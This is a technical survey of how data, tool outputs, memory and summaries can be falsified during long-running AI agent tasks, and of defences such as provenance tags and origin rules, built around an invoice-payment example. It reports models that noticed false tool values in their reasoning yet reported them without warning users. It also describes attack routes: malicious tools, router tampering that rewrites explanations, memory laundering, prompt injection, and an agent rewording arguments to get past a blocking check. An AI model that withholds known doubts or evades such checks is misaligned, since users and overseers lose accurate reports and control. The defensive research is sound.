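# Integrity checking of intermediate data and tool outputs in long-running AI agents

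## What can be altered during a long task, and what a check can establish

Integrity checking means testing data before using it, to find changes that nobody authorised or intended. It is an old part of computing. In their 2025 essay *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer count checksums, the undo button and rebooting to a known good state as integrity features. AI agents need integrity checks because they act on values that other programs produced, or that they produced themselves much earlier.

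A long-running agent is a language model that works through many steps, calling tools and keeping notes, with little human attention between steps. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) observes that such an agent may make thousands of tool calls for every few decisions that a person looks at. An integrity check is a test, during the task, of whether a value is unchanged, comes from a permitted origin or agrees with other evidence. Its detection rate is the share of corrupted values (or corrupted runs) that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean ones that it flags.

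### How the agent works

The model only turns text into text. An ordinary program, the host, sends it text and acts on its replies. *MemLineage* (2026), a proposal for protecting agents' memory, describes the host as a process that drives the model in a loop, calling tools and consulting memory between turns. On each pass, the host sends the model the task, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a final answer or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. If the reply is a tool call, the host runs the tool, appends whatever it returns (the tool output) to the record, and sends everything to the model again.

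That record is the context, and the model has only the context and its training to work from. At step 300, a figure that a database returned at step 12 is a string of characters somewhere in a very long text. An intermediate value is any figure, name, file or conclusion that arises during the task and is used in a later step.

Contexts fill up. He (2026), in *Context engineering*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, ran a research agent over eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). After five turns the context held 335,279 tokens, 96% of them file contents. Some models stop at 200,000, and recall gets worse well before the limit. He describes three remedies:

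- Clearing deletes old tool outputs and leaves a placeholder, on the assumption that the agent can call the tool again.
- Compaction has a model write a summary, which then replaces the older context.
- Memory consists of records that the agent stores outside the context and reads back later, in the same task or another one.

In He's run, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced all eight documents. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on validating such summaries, describes compaction as a routine part of long tasks and no longer a last resort. Clearing can also change the data an agent works from, because a second call may not return the same result as the first if, for example, an exchange rate has changed.

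### One payment, and the places where it can go wrong

Suppose a British company has an agent reconcile and pay three invoices from a supplier, for €4,200, €3,150 and €1,850. The agent looks up the supplier's account number in the company's supplier record. A calculation tool adds up the invoices and returns €9,200. A web page gives an exchange rate of 0.86 pounds to the euro, so the amount due is £7,912. On the second day a manager approves the payment in writing, and the agent notes the approval in its memory. The agent pays the supplier on the fourth day.

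The payment is a consequential action, a step with effects outside the agent. The account number, total, exchange rate and approval are its critical data, values that would change a consequential action or the final answer if they were wrong. In the same four days the agent handles hundreds of other values, such as delivery dates and item descriptions, and most of them could be wrong without affecting the payment.

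The account number can already be wrong in the supplier record, either because a clerk mistyped it or because someone with access edited it. The lookup tool then returns the wrong number even though it is working correctly.

Tools can also introduce false data. For example, a lookup that matches on company names may return the record of a similarly named firm. This is silent corruption, meaning a false value in the normal format with no error message. The agent adopts the value if it uses it in its answer or in an action. A tool may also be hostile. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, stresses that such a tool needs no break-in, because users install it and the agent selects it during normal work. Even a tool with a good record can become malicious. Lotfi and Karim describe postmark-mcp, an e-mail package that behaved correctly for fifteen releases until one added line began copying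 every outgoing message to an attacker. That line leaked data without falsifying any, but a line that swaps account numbers could have been added the same way.

Data can also be altered in transit. Many agents reach their model through a router, a service that offers several model providers behind one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that encryption does not prevent tampering by the router, because the agent's encrypted connection ends there and the router opens a second one to the provider. The router can therefore read every tool input and output as plain text. To the agent, a substituted response looks the same as the provider's own. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) models several degrees of interference with a coding agent. In one, the router adds a malicious tool call to the model's response. In another, it also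 rewrites the model's explanation to match. If a router changed the account in a payment call this way, it would also supply a plausible reason for paying that account, and a person reading the log afterwards would see nothing odd.

The agent's own notes are the fourth thing that can be altered. For example, an e-mail about "new bank details" might arrive on the second day, and the agent might save the number in its memory as the supplier's account without recording that it came from an e-mail. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this loss memory provenance laundering. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, adds that an attack that reaches memory outlasts the run in which it began.

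The last place where data can be altered is the summary, which researchers have measured the most. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) states formally that after compaction, the replacement text is the only history available to the agent and to every later compaction. *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that a summary of a summary loses even more, though a host can make up for this by keeping every message and letting the agent search them.

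Some values are lost when an agent's context is summarized. In the test run, He searched the summary for six details and found all three main facts but none of the three values from appendix tables. This was a single run, and He chose the table values expecting them to be lost, but an account number is more like a table value than a main fact, so it may be lost too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a summary made in the middle of a line of reasoning that removed four facts the agent had already verified, so the model had to guess. A guessed account number can have the right number of digits and so pass a format check.

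Other entries are made up by the summariser. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 26,881 entries in 667 summaries by OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, and checked whether a tool output or the previous summary supported each one. Only 3.4% of exact identifiers were unsupported, compared with 21.0% of decisions, 67.7% of open to-dos and 86.1% of pending user requests. These figures are upper limits because the model that labelled the entries erred towards "unsupported". However, an error carried over from the previous summary counts as supported. Min and Chen also traced 35 failed runs and found that 29 failed through an action that carried out a specific summary entry. Only four of those 29 entries had support in the tool outputs.

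*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often whole tasks still succeed after an agent's history is summarised. Chen and colleagues took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, had a model cut the history to about a tenth of its length partway through, and let the agent continue with no more actions than the original run had left. On average 56.7% of the tasks still succeeded, and 68.5% did with the best of twelve summarising models. A tenth is a severe cut, and a task can fail without any value in the summary being false. But some failures came from summaries that presented tentative evidence as settled. A summary would make this error if it read "payment approved" when the manager had written that payment was fine once the delivery note for the third invoice had come in.

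Their results also differ by kind of task. As the cut came later, results on search tasks fell from 52.9% to 34.6%, while those on programming tasks rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this difference to programming work being stored in files that survive the summary, while search findings exist mostly in the context. An account number is safer from summarisation errors in a file for the same reason, although the file is another thing somebody can edit.

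### Unchanged, from a permitted origin, true

The word "integrity" covers three separate questions about such a value, and *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) has a term for each. Data integrity means that the data has not been changed, destroyed or lost, either without authority or by accident. Source integrity is the degree to which the source of the data deserves trust. Correctness integrity means that the information the data represents is accurate and consistent. Shirey warns against using the last term without defining it, so it is clearer to ask whether the value is unchanged since someone recorded it, whether it comes from a permitted origin, and whether it is true. The origin, or provenance, is the source or chain of sources behind the value.

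A value can pass the first test and fail the second. On the fourth day, the account number in the agent's memory still matches what the agent wrote down two days earlier, but it came from a stranger's e-mail, and the only permitted source for account numbers is the supplier record.

Data that passes the second check can also be false. Schneier and Ottenheimer list the Mars Climate Orbiter, which burned up in 1999 because Lockheed Martin supplied thrust figures in pound-seconds and NASA's navigation program processed them as newton-seconds. The figures came from the right supplier, and no one had tampered with them. The invoice agent can make the same mistake if the permitted exchange-rate page gives euros per pound instead of pounds per euro. The agent would then multiply by 1.16 instead of 0.86, and the company would pay £10,672 for a bill of £7,912.

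Only independent evidence can help answer the third question. Evidence is independent if the fault or attacker behind the first value could not have altered it too. A second website that copies its rates from the first is not independent.

If the answer to the first question is no, the value may still be correct. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so a check that compares today's account number with last month's will flag a legitimate update as well as a fraudulent one.

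### False data and hidden instructions, accident and attack

Much of the work on securing agents deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Lotfi and Karim cite EchoLeak, where a crafted e-mail made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out confidential material without any action by the user. The attack works because a model receives its instructions and the material it is processing in the same stream of text.

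A false account number contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for hidden commands won't detect it. The agent does what its user asked, but with a wrong input. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between injected commands and content that sways the agent's judgment without commanding anything, such as a paper containing self-praise aimed at an automated reviewer. For the second kind, it sets the condition J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where q is the user's request, d the data the agent must read, J the agent's decision, and δ an addition that has no bearing on the right answer. The condition holds if the addition doesn't change the decision. It doesn't cover falsified values, because a swapped account number does bear on the right answer, and an agent that reasons perfectly from the altered record will still pay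 the wrong party.

Data can be falsified by accident or by attack. Shirey uses "corruption" for both: tampering and malicious software, but also human error, hardware and software faults, and lightning. Either can do serious damage. In Schneier and Ottenheimer's examples, a corrupted database file stopped all departing flights in the United States in 2023, and attackers who altered SolarWinds' software as the company packaged it went unnoticed for 14 months. For someone building a check, the difference is that an attacker chooses which value to change. A software fault hits values indiscriminately, and the result is often absurd enough to notice. An attacker can replace an account number with another valid one and also alter the record that a suspicious person would compare it with, if that record is within reach.

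### Digests, authentication codes and signatures

Several standard tools detect changes to data but do not prevent them, a limit that Shirey states for any data integrity service. A simple checksum can be enough to catch accidental changes. The simplest, a single parity bit, detects an error only when an odd number of bits have flipped.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from data of any length. The same data always gives the same digest, and changing even one digit gives a different one. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same digest. But the function is public and uses no secret, so an intruder who can overwrite both the account number and its stored digest can compute a new digest to match the altered number, and the check won't detect the change.

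A message authentication code closes that gap by mixing a secret key into the computation, so only someone who holds the key can produce a valid code. Because the sender and recipient share the key, the code cannot show which of them made it.

To create a digital signature, the signer computes a digest of the data and transforms it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the data is unchanged and that the holder of the private key signed it. This assurance depends on who holds the private key. In *MemLineage*, the host keeps the keys and signs the memory entries.

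In the invoice example, the company can sign each supplier record once a clerk has confirmed it, and the manager can sign the approval together with its condition about the delivery note. The host can store a digest of the total as soon as the calculation tool returns it, which will expose any later change but can't show whether the tool added correctly. If the operator of the exchange-rate page signs its figures, the signature proves that the operator published 1.16, but the agent could still apply the rate in the wrong direction.

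## What agents notice without added checks

How much an added check helps depends on how many false values the model would have caught without it. Researchers measure this by planting false values in tool outputs and counting how many the agent adopts. *Tools Fail* (2024) used a calculator that returned wrong results. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with web search, a code executor, and a sub-agent, which is a second model that the agent can send to read something and report back.

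### How the false values were planted

The agents used web search to answer 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results in natural-sounding text to support a false answer, and removed the correct answer wherever it found it. Some of the false answers were plausible, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor. Others were unrelated to the question, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor. A third set consisted of invented names and absurd figures.

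In the sub-agent test, the agent had to summarise three papers or novels from a five-sentence report on each, without seeing the texts themselves. In one version, a false statement replaced the report's main claim, so the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared to use convolution instead of attention. In the other, the report kept its original claims but contained an additional false one.

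For the code executor, the agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by writing short programs. The programs ran correctly, but the test then replaced every number o in the output with

o′ = s · o · r^d, where r = 1 + p/100.

Here p sets the size of the error, d (+1 or −1) determines whether the number grows or shrinks, and s (+1 or −1) determines whether it keeps its sign. With p between 1 and 100, the result was off by 1% to a factor of two. With p between 101 and 10,000, it was off by a factor of two to 101.

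The adoption rate is how often the false value ended up in the final answer in runs where a tool had returned it. Agents use tools to learn what they don't know, so a high adoption rate is not a fault in itself. Yang and colleagues therefore also had each model answer every question three times without the tool. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model got right in at least two of those three attempts.

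| Tool | False value | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Unrelated | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Web search | Invented or absurd | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | Main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Off by up to a factor of 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | Off by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

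The override rates are more worrying. All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II after a corrupted search. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, but they reported the executor's false number on about half or more of the problems they could solve.

No model resisted bad output from all three tools. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the smaller arithmetic errors, the lowest rate of any model, but 67.7% of the plausible search results. Builders therefore learn little about how a model will treat one tool by testing it with another.

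### Which false values stand out

Agents rejected false values more often when they had something to compare them with. They adopted invented answers about three times as often as unrelated search answers, probably because an invented name is the right type of answer and nothing in the model's training contradicts it. An unrelated answer is often the wrong type, such as a number when the question asks for a person.

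The arithmetic results fit the same explanation. Agents adopted 14.7% of the smaller errors that also reversed the sign, and 56.3% of those that kept it. Among the errors that kept the sign, they adopted 20.5% in additions and 64.4% in multiplications, presumably because a model can estimate a sum more easily than a product. Going by these figures, the invoice agent from the earlier example would be much more likely to notice a wrong total for the three invoices (an addition) than a wrong conversion of that total into pounds (a multiplication).

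Adoption also rose with the novelty of the material, from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for facts that change quickly. With sub-agent reports, it was 24.0% for papers from before the models' training data ended and 55.4% for later papers. Most of what a long-running agent handles, such as prices, balances and the contents of a company's own database, is also new to the model.

### Harder tasks and stronger models

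Yang and colleagues repeated the test on tasks closer to real work. In one task, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts using a sub-agent's reading report in which one decisive sentence was false. They adopted the false answer in 94.7% of cases. With correct reports they had answered 99.2% of the questions correctly, so the report largely determined the answer. The adoption rate was 58.9% on questions that needed several searches and 21.5% on math word problems.

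Six of the models also did 54 tasks that required two tools to look up a literary fact, find the matching number in a table and use it in a calculation. When the tools returned correct outputs, the models answered correctly 98.4% of the time with search and the code executor, and 98.8% with the sub-agent and the code executor. When both tools returned plausible false values, accuracy fell to 19.8% and 26.2%, respectively. The test is severe because neither tool returned correct values, but its tasks were also far shorter than those of an agent that works for days.

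The 14 models did not include the largest commercial ones, so a smaller test covered GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Each answered 90 of the search questions once without the tool and once with plausible false results. Adoption ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%, and override from 33.3% to 40.0%. The sample is too small to rank the four models (for Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% interval for override runs from 13.6% to 54.5%), but the results make it unlikely that a stronger model alone solves the problem.

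### Noticing an error and using the value anyway

Some agents did notice that something was wrong. Most models made more tool calls when the outputs were false, and nearly all did so with the code executor. The reasoning that models write before they answer is better evidence. It is available in full for two Qwen models, and Yang and colleagues examined the runs in which these models had adopted one of the smaller arithmetic errors. In its reasoning, Qwen3-235B noted a problem with the output in 96.0% of these runs and wrote the correct number in 64.2%. It then gave the false number as its answer, and it warned the user in only 6.9% of the runs. Qwen3-30B noted a problem in 87.9% of its runs and wrote the correct number in 73.0%, but never warned the user.

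These percentages count even remarks about rounding or formatting as mentions of a problem. The sample includes only runs that ended in adoption, so it doesn't show how often a doubt led the agent to correct its answer. The GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning, and often no summary at all. The GPT models' summaries mentioned a problem in 4% to 15% of cases, but a summary may leave out a doubt that the full reasoning contained.

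The other models rarely gave warnings either. Across search and code execution, 4.2% of answers containing a false value included a warning. Most of these warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer-30B, which gave them in about half of its search answers. Excluding that model, the rate was 1.5%.

The models often knew enough to do better. When six of them received the executor's false number as information from the user, they adopted it 1.8% of the time, compared with 40.2% when it came from a tool call. The agent also had no tool available in the first condition. Even so, weak arithmetic doesn't explain why the models deferred to the tool, since they worked out the sum themselves when the number came from the user. The source made little difference for search results, which the models adopted 77.4% of the time from the user and 75.4% from the tool.

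In a second case, *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) had agents give financial advice to ten investors in 23-turn conversations. Each conversation ran twice, once with correct market data and once with manipulated data. The manipulation reversed the 1-to-5 risk scale by replacing each score r with 6 − r, so that a speculative share such as Tesla appeared to be among the safest. It also adjusted the volatility figures to match and added misleading headlines.

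With the manipulated data, the seven models in this first version recommended products too risky for the investor in 65% to 93% of turns. No agent questioned the data in any of the 1,563 manipulated turns. The standard measure of recommendation quality hardly changed, so an operator who watched only that score would have seen nothing wrong. It measures how highly experts rank a product and does not account for the investor's risk tolerance.

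*Sell Me This Stock*, a later version with eight models, gives a slightly different count. Claude Sonnet detected the manipulation in about 2% of turns, but its recommendations stayed the same. (Another abstract of the paper still reports that no agent objected in any turn.) *Sell Me This Stock* also tested a cross-check against the model's training knowledge. With a leading model, the cross-check flagged the manipulated data in 99% to 100% of turns. The flags went to the model, which kept relying on the false scores, and the advice as a whole was no more suitable than before.

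The two groups disagree about whether more capable models do better. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer false values, though not with every tool. Wu and colleagues found that stronger models gave more unsuitable advice, which they attribute to these models following instructions and tool data more faithfully. Both effects may be real, since a larger model stores more facts that could contradict a tool's output but has also had more training in using tools as intended.

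### Attempts to make the model more sceptical

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction. Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models. They measured how often the models adopted plausible false values and how accurate they were when given correct outputs, since an agent that distrusts every output isn't useful.

| Instruction | Search: adoption | Sub-agent: adoption | Code executor: adoption | Search: accuracy with correct outputs |
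|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% |
| Compare the output with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% |
| If there is a conflict, make a different follow-up check | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% |
| Disclose any conflict to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% |

Yang and colleagues recommend the follow-up check, which barely reduced accuracy. Comparing with prior knowledge lowered adoption of false results more for two of the three tools, but it also reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy on search questions from 90.7% to 71.5% when the search results were correct. The effect of the follow-up check also varied by model. It cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of false arithmetic from 60.4% to 31.3%, but Qwen3-30B adopted more of the false sub-agent reports with the check than without it.

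The follow-up check may also have looked weaker than it is, because the agents were told to seek independent evidence but had none available except their own knowledge. A second search passed through the same rewriting as the first, a repeated request to the sub-agent returned the same report, and the executor multiplied every number by the same factor. The value of an instruction to verify is therefore limited by the second source that the builder provides. In *Sell Me This Stock*, for example, asking the financial agents to verify their advice failed because they checked it against the manipulated data.

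Reliability labels had a small effect. When each search result carried the label "low" and the agent was told to take labels into account, the share of false values that agents used fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. Naming a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, lowered it to between 71.1% and 72.4%, with no sign that agents trusted Reddit less than Reuters. Without the instruction, labels made no statistically significant difference.

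Further training did little better. The most consistent method, direct preference optimisation, shows the model pairs of responses to the same false output and rewards it for preferring the one that resists. It lowered adoption of false outputs by 4.7 percentage points in one model and by less than 1.5 points in two others, where the change could be due to chance. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful resistance raised its adoption from 68.8% to 78.6%. The training runs were small, with 327 pairs for the first method and 258 examples for the second, and the examples came from a different model. They are weak evidence of what a developer could achieve with far more data.

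The last approach uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these numbers to tell correct executor outputs from false ones, using only runs in which the model had accepted the output. Given one of each, the classifier would pick out the false one more than 99% of the time. They then used activation steering, shifting the activations in the direction associated with false outputs while the model was writing. With a gentle shift, Qwen3-30B's adoption fell from 58% to 45%, and its accuracy with false outputs rose from 23% to 29%. The strongest shift cut adoption to 3%, but the model gave a correct answer only 10% of the time even when the executor was working properly. Steering did not improve accuracy by a comparable amount in the other two models.

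The classifier could serve as a detector, since it evidently picks up information that the model fails to use. But it was trained on labelled examples of one kind of corruption in one tool, so it may be less accurate on other kinds, such as a swapped account number. It also needs access to the model's internals, which developers don't have when they use a model hosted by a provider.

### How well agents check their own work

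Agents do check things without prompting. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well ten agents that carry out computing tasks by typing commands found their own mistakes. Nobody had tampered with the data, and the test results the agents saw were real.

For each run, language model judges located the first point at which the agent had a complete solution. Luo and colleagues rebuilt the state of the computer at that point and graded it with the benchmark's official tests. They could then compare the true grade with the result of the agent's own check.

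The agents checked their solutions in 99.53% of cases. They detected 61.43% of the wrong ones and repaired 49.36% of those, so they fixed roughly 30% of the wrong first solutions. Checking still helped, as the share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first version and the last. Repair rates varied most between agents, from 24% in the weakest to 76% in the strongest.

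When an agent's check reported an error, there was one 92.65% of the time. When it reported none, the solution was correct only 51.52% of the time. The second figure is low because most first solutions were wrong. The reported rates imply that about 31 in 100 were correct. An agent that passes 90% of correct solutions and 39% of wrong ones will pass about 28 of those 31 and 27 of the other 69, so about half of the solutions it passes are wrong.

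Neither figure applies to tool outputs, because most of them are correct. Suppose an agent were equally good at checking returned values, and one value in 100 was false. Over 99% of the values it passed would be correct, but mainly because nearly all values were correct before checking. It would also flag up to 10% of correct values, producing about 16 false alarms for each real one. This is only an illustration, but it shows why a builder needs the detection rate and the false alarm rate, rather than the share of alarms that were correct in someone else's test.

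Training can improve self-checking. Luo and colleagues had a weaker model produce a first solution and a stronger one check and repair it, then trained the weaker model on those checks and repairs. Its success rate on the benchmark rose by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the model. However, the benchmark's mistakes are unintentional and its test results are accurate, so the gain may not extend to tools that return false values.

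### What this means for the invoice agent

A builder can expect the model to catch some false values, mainly those that conflict with information it already has or can easily work out. It may well notice that €4,200, €3,150 and €1,850 do not add up to −€9,200. If the exchange-rate page gives 1.16 instead of 0.86, the model can probably recognize from older rates that this is unusual. But it may note this in its reasoning and still pay £10,672.

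A host that can read the agent's reasoning could search it for such doubts and hold the payment when it finds any. This would catch some errors that the final answer does not reveal. The published figures on these doubts cover only runs with false values, so it is unknown how often the check would also stop correct payments.

A wrong account number with the right number of digits, however, contradicts nothing in the model's training data, because the supplier's real number was never there. The same is true of the manager's approval. For values like these, a builder should assume that the agent will use whatever the tool or memory returns, even with a more capable model.

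## Listing the critical data and the permitted origin of each value

The company in the invoice example knows before the agent starts that a payment will need an account number, an amount and an approval. It can list where each may come from, and the host can check every proposed payment against that list. This check runs in ordinary program code, so its result doesn't depend on the model detecting an error.

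The procedure has four steps:

1. List the consequential actions.
2. For each action, list the arguments that would do harm if they were wrong.
3. For each of those arguments, state the permitted origins.
4. When the agent proposes the action, check the origin of every listed argument, and run the tool only if all of them pass.

For the invoice agent, the list could look like this:

| Action | Argument | Permitted origin | What the rule stops |
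|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Recipient's account | This supplier's entry in the supplier record | The number from the "new bank details" e-mail |
| Pay | Amount in pounds | The three invoices, the calculation tool and the approved exchange-rate page | A rate from another website |
| Pay | Approval | A message from the manager's verified account | The agent's own note that the manager approved |
| Pay | Payment reference | Any | Nothing |
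| Change the supplier record | Bank details | A clerk who has confirmed them | Any number the agent has read |

A payment tool doesn't normally take an approval as an argument, but the host can require one as if it did. Without the last row, the agent could copy the number from the e-mail into the company's supplier record, and on the fourth day the number would pass the rule for recipients.

The list covers arguments as well as tools because permission to use the payment tool doesn't determine whom the agent may pay. *From Agent Traces to Trust* notes that a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from untrusted or wrongly generated values.

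A second model that judges each call is a less dependable safeguard. *PROVISO* (2026) reports a banking test in which the user asked for an extra Spotify payment after a price rise. The subject line of a transaction contained a different account number and an instruction to update a scheduled payment. The agent proposed the update with that account as the recipient, and the guard model allowed it. A rule that allowed only the account used for the earlier Spotify payment as the recipient would have blocked the call without interpreting any text.

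The host should run the check immediately before the tool call, since the agent can change an argument at any point until then. Approvals need the same protection, because an argument could change after a person approves the call. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data through tool calls, ties a person's confirmation to a digest of the complete call, so changing any argument cancels the confirmation. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for tool calls that similarly ties approvals to exact arguments. Its approvals also expire, by default after 30 minutes or three uses. The invoice company would have to change both settings, because two days pass between approval and payment, and each approval should cover only one payment.

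AGATE accepts an approval only if the host reports it as an event. In one test, a file in the agent's memory falsely claimed that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. The gate refused the refund call when the operator had not authorised any tools in advance. If the operator had broadly allowed the refund tool, the call would have passed the authorisation check without any approval. A company would lose this protection in the same way if it put its payment tool on a general list of allowed tools.

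### The Clark-Wilson model

The idea is older than language models. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) observed that most discussions of computer security were about secrecy, while businesses mainly needed their data to be correct. They based an integrity policy on commercial data processing.

Their model divides data into constrained items, which the system must verify and only certified programs may change, and unconstrained items, such as anything a user types in. A certified program that receives an unconstrained item must convert it into a valid constrained item or reject it. The paper prompted a workshop on integrity policy in October of the same year, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

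In the invoice example, the supplier record is constrained data and the e-mail is unconstrained. The clerk's confirmation is the procedure that can turn a number from an e-mail into an entry in the record. This division is harder to maintain in an agent than in a conventional accounting program, where the code determines which field goes where. A language model receives both kinds of data in the same context and can copy any part of it into any tool-call argument.

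### Keeping track of origins across several steps

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a check called PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts) that applies a separate rule to each argument of a tool call. In the main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and e-mail the summary to the user's boss. The web page has to supply the body of the e-mail but must not supply the recipient. A single rule for the whole call would either block the user's request or let the page redirect the e-mail.

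PACT gives every tool a contract with one entry per argument. The entry assigns the argument one of six roles:

- target, such as a recipient, web address or file path
- command
- credential, such as a password
- content, such as the body of a message
- selector, which picks out an object
- control, such as a setting that allows overwriting

It also specifies a minimum trust level, any forbidden origins, and any obligations, which are conditions to meet before the call. From highest to lowest, the trust levels are constants set by the software, the user's instructions, the output of internal tools, and external content such as web pages and e-mails.

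Each value in the run has a tag ⟨O, τ, B⟩, where O is the set of its origins, τ its trust level and B its unmet obligations. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

When two values are combined, the result keeps the origins and obligations of both and takes the lower of their trust levels. Before a call, PACT checks that each argument has a high enough trust level, no forbidden origin and no unmet obligations. If any argument fails, PACT blocks the call.

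The account number from the "new bank details" e-mail shows why origins must accumulate. Once the agent has summarised the e-mail and stored the summary, a check of only the last step would trace the number to the agent's own memory. With merged tags, the e-mail is still among the number's origins, so the payment fails. When Fan and colleagues tested PACT without this accumulation in a controlled experiment, the agent completed as many honest tasks as with it, but the share of attacks stopped fell from 100% to 80%.

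*Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses the same history to count how many consecutive untrusted retrievals a value has passed through. It treats two or more as a sign that someone has laundered an injected value. If it can't identify a value's source, it treats the value as hostile.

Merging also lowers the trust level of legitimate values. The £7,912 amount comes from the invoices and a web page, so PACT would tag it as external content. Even the account number from the supplier record would fail under the default settings, because a target needs at least the trust level of a user instruction and internal tools rank below that. The company could assign the supplier record a higher level. For the amount, it could use PACT's certificates, which let a trusted program clear a value for particular roles without deleting its origins. The program might confirm that the rate came from the approved page and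 repeat the multiplication.

In practice, the hardest part is attaching the right tags. The model's reply is plain text, so PACT must infer where each argument came from. It looks for an exact match among the user's inputs and earlier tool outputs, then for a recognisable transformation of a known value. If it finds neither, it assigns a low trust level to arguments such as recipients and asks a language model to classify the rest. On 20 real tools, this process identified the correct origin 77.4% of the time, and the automatically written contracts had the correct role for 87.1% of arguments.

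These errors explain most of the difference between PACT's results in controlled and realistic tests. When Fan and colleagues supplied the true origins, PACT allowed every honest call and blocked every attack across 17 test cases. With 10% of the roles in its contracts wrong at random, it still stopped 94.5% of attacks, but it stopped only 40% when every target was mislabelled as content. Giving a tool's output too high a trust level was another serious error, so the company should raise the level of the supplier record only if it controls who can edit it.

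### Matching a value against trusted text

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, avoid reconstructing how the agent arrived at a value. Their check, Routed Origin Policy Enforcement, asks whether the proposed value appears in full in a text from a permitted source. Three kinds of text can qualify, which they call trust anchors:

- the user's request and the user's identity on the platform
- content from a source that the user named and whose identity the platform has verified, such as the sender of an authenticated e-mail
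- the user's own records, such as a log of completed orders

ROPE treats everything else as text an attacker may have written. It classifies tool outputs by the tool that returned them and the identity the platform attached, without reading their contents. In an order history, for example, it trusts the order numbers but not the product descriptions, which come from sellers. It trusts no part of a web page or file that the platform cannot trace to a verified author, even if the user asked the agent to read it.

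The developer lists the tools that change something and their sensitive arguments once for each set of tools, and assigns each argument a default rule. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 draft this list from the tool descriptions and then reviewed it. A rule can accept values only from the request, from the request and verified sources that the user named, or from the request and the user's records. It can also limit an argument to a single value or a short set of values. For irreversible actions such as deleting a code repository, the default is to accept no value until the request names the target. Some arguments, such as the text of an e-mail, may have no restriction.

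Before each task, another language model, the router, adapts the rules to the request. It receives the request, the list and trusted account information, but no tool outputs, so injected text cannot influence it. The rules then stay fixed for the task, although the agent can find new permitted values as it reads more trusted text.

When the agent proposes an action, the host compares strings without using a language model. A value must match in full, so a trusted text that contains notevil.com does not permit evil.com. If an argument is a list, every element must pass.

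The host's check is harder to evade if it requires a match with trusted text than if it searches for material to block. AGATE's data check blocks an outgoing call if it finds untrusted or protected material in it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the agent rewrote the arguments after such a refusal and then succeeded in permanently deleting e-mails with a simulated tool. The check in *The Claws in Plain Sight* can also miss paraphrases and calculations it hasn't registered. ROPE requires a match with trusted text, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising a false account number.

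Ma and colleagues prove that every value ROPE accepts under an origin rule appears in one of the sources permitted by that rule. The proof depends on three assumptions:

- The platform's identity labels are correct.
- The user's records contain only values of trusted origin.
- The list includes every tool that changes something and every argument that can do harm.

The second assumption could fail during the task because the agent may write to the records. ROPE therefore requires a value written to a record to pass a rule at least as strict as any rule that later relies on it. In the invoice example, the row for changing the supplier record applies this requirement. A digest or signature on the record can show changes made outside the agent.

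They also prove that rewording untrusted text cannot change ROPE's decision about a given value, though it can still change which actions the agent attempts. Neither proof establishes that the value is true or that the agent is using it for the right purpose.

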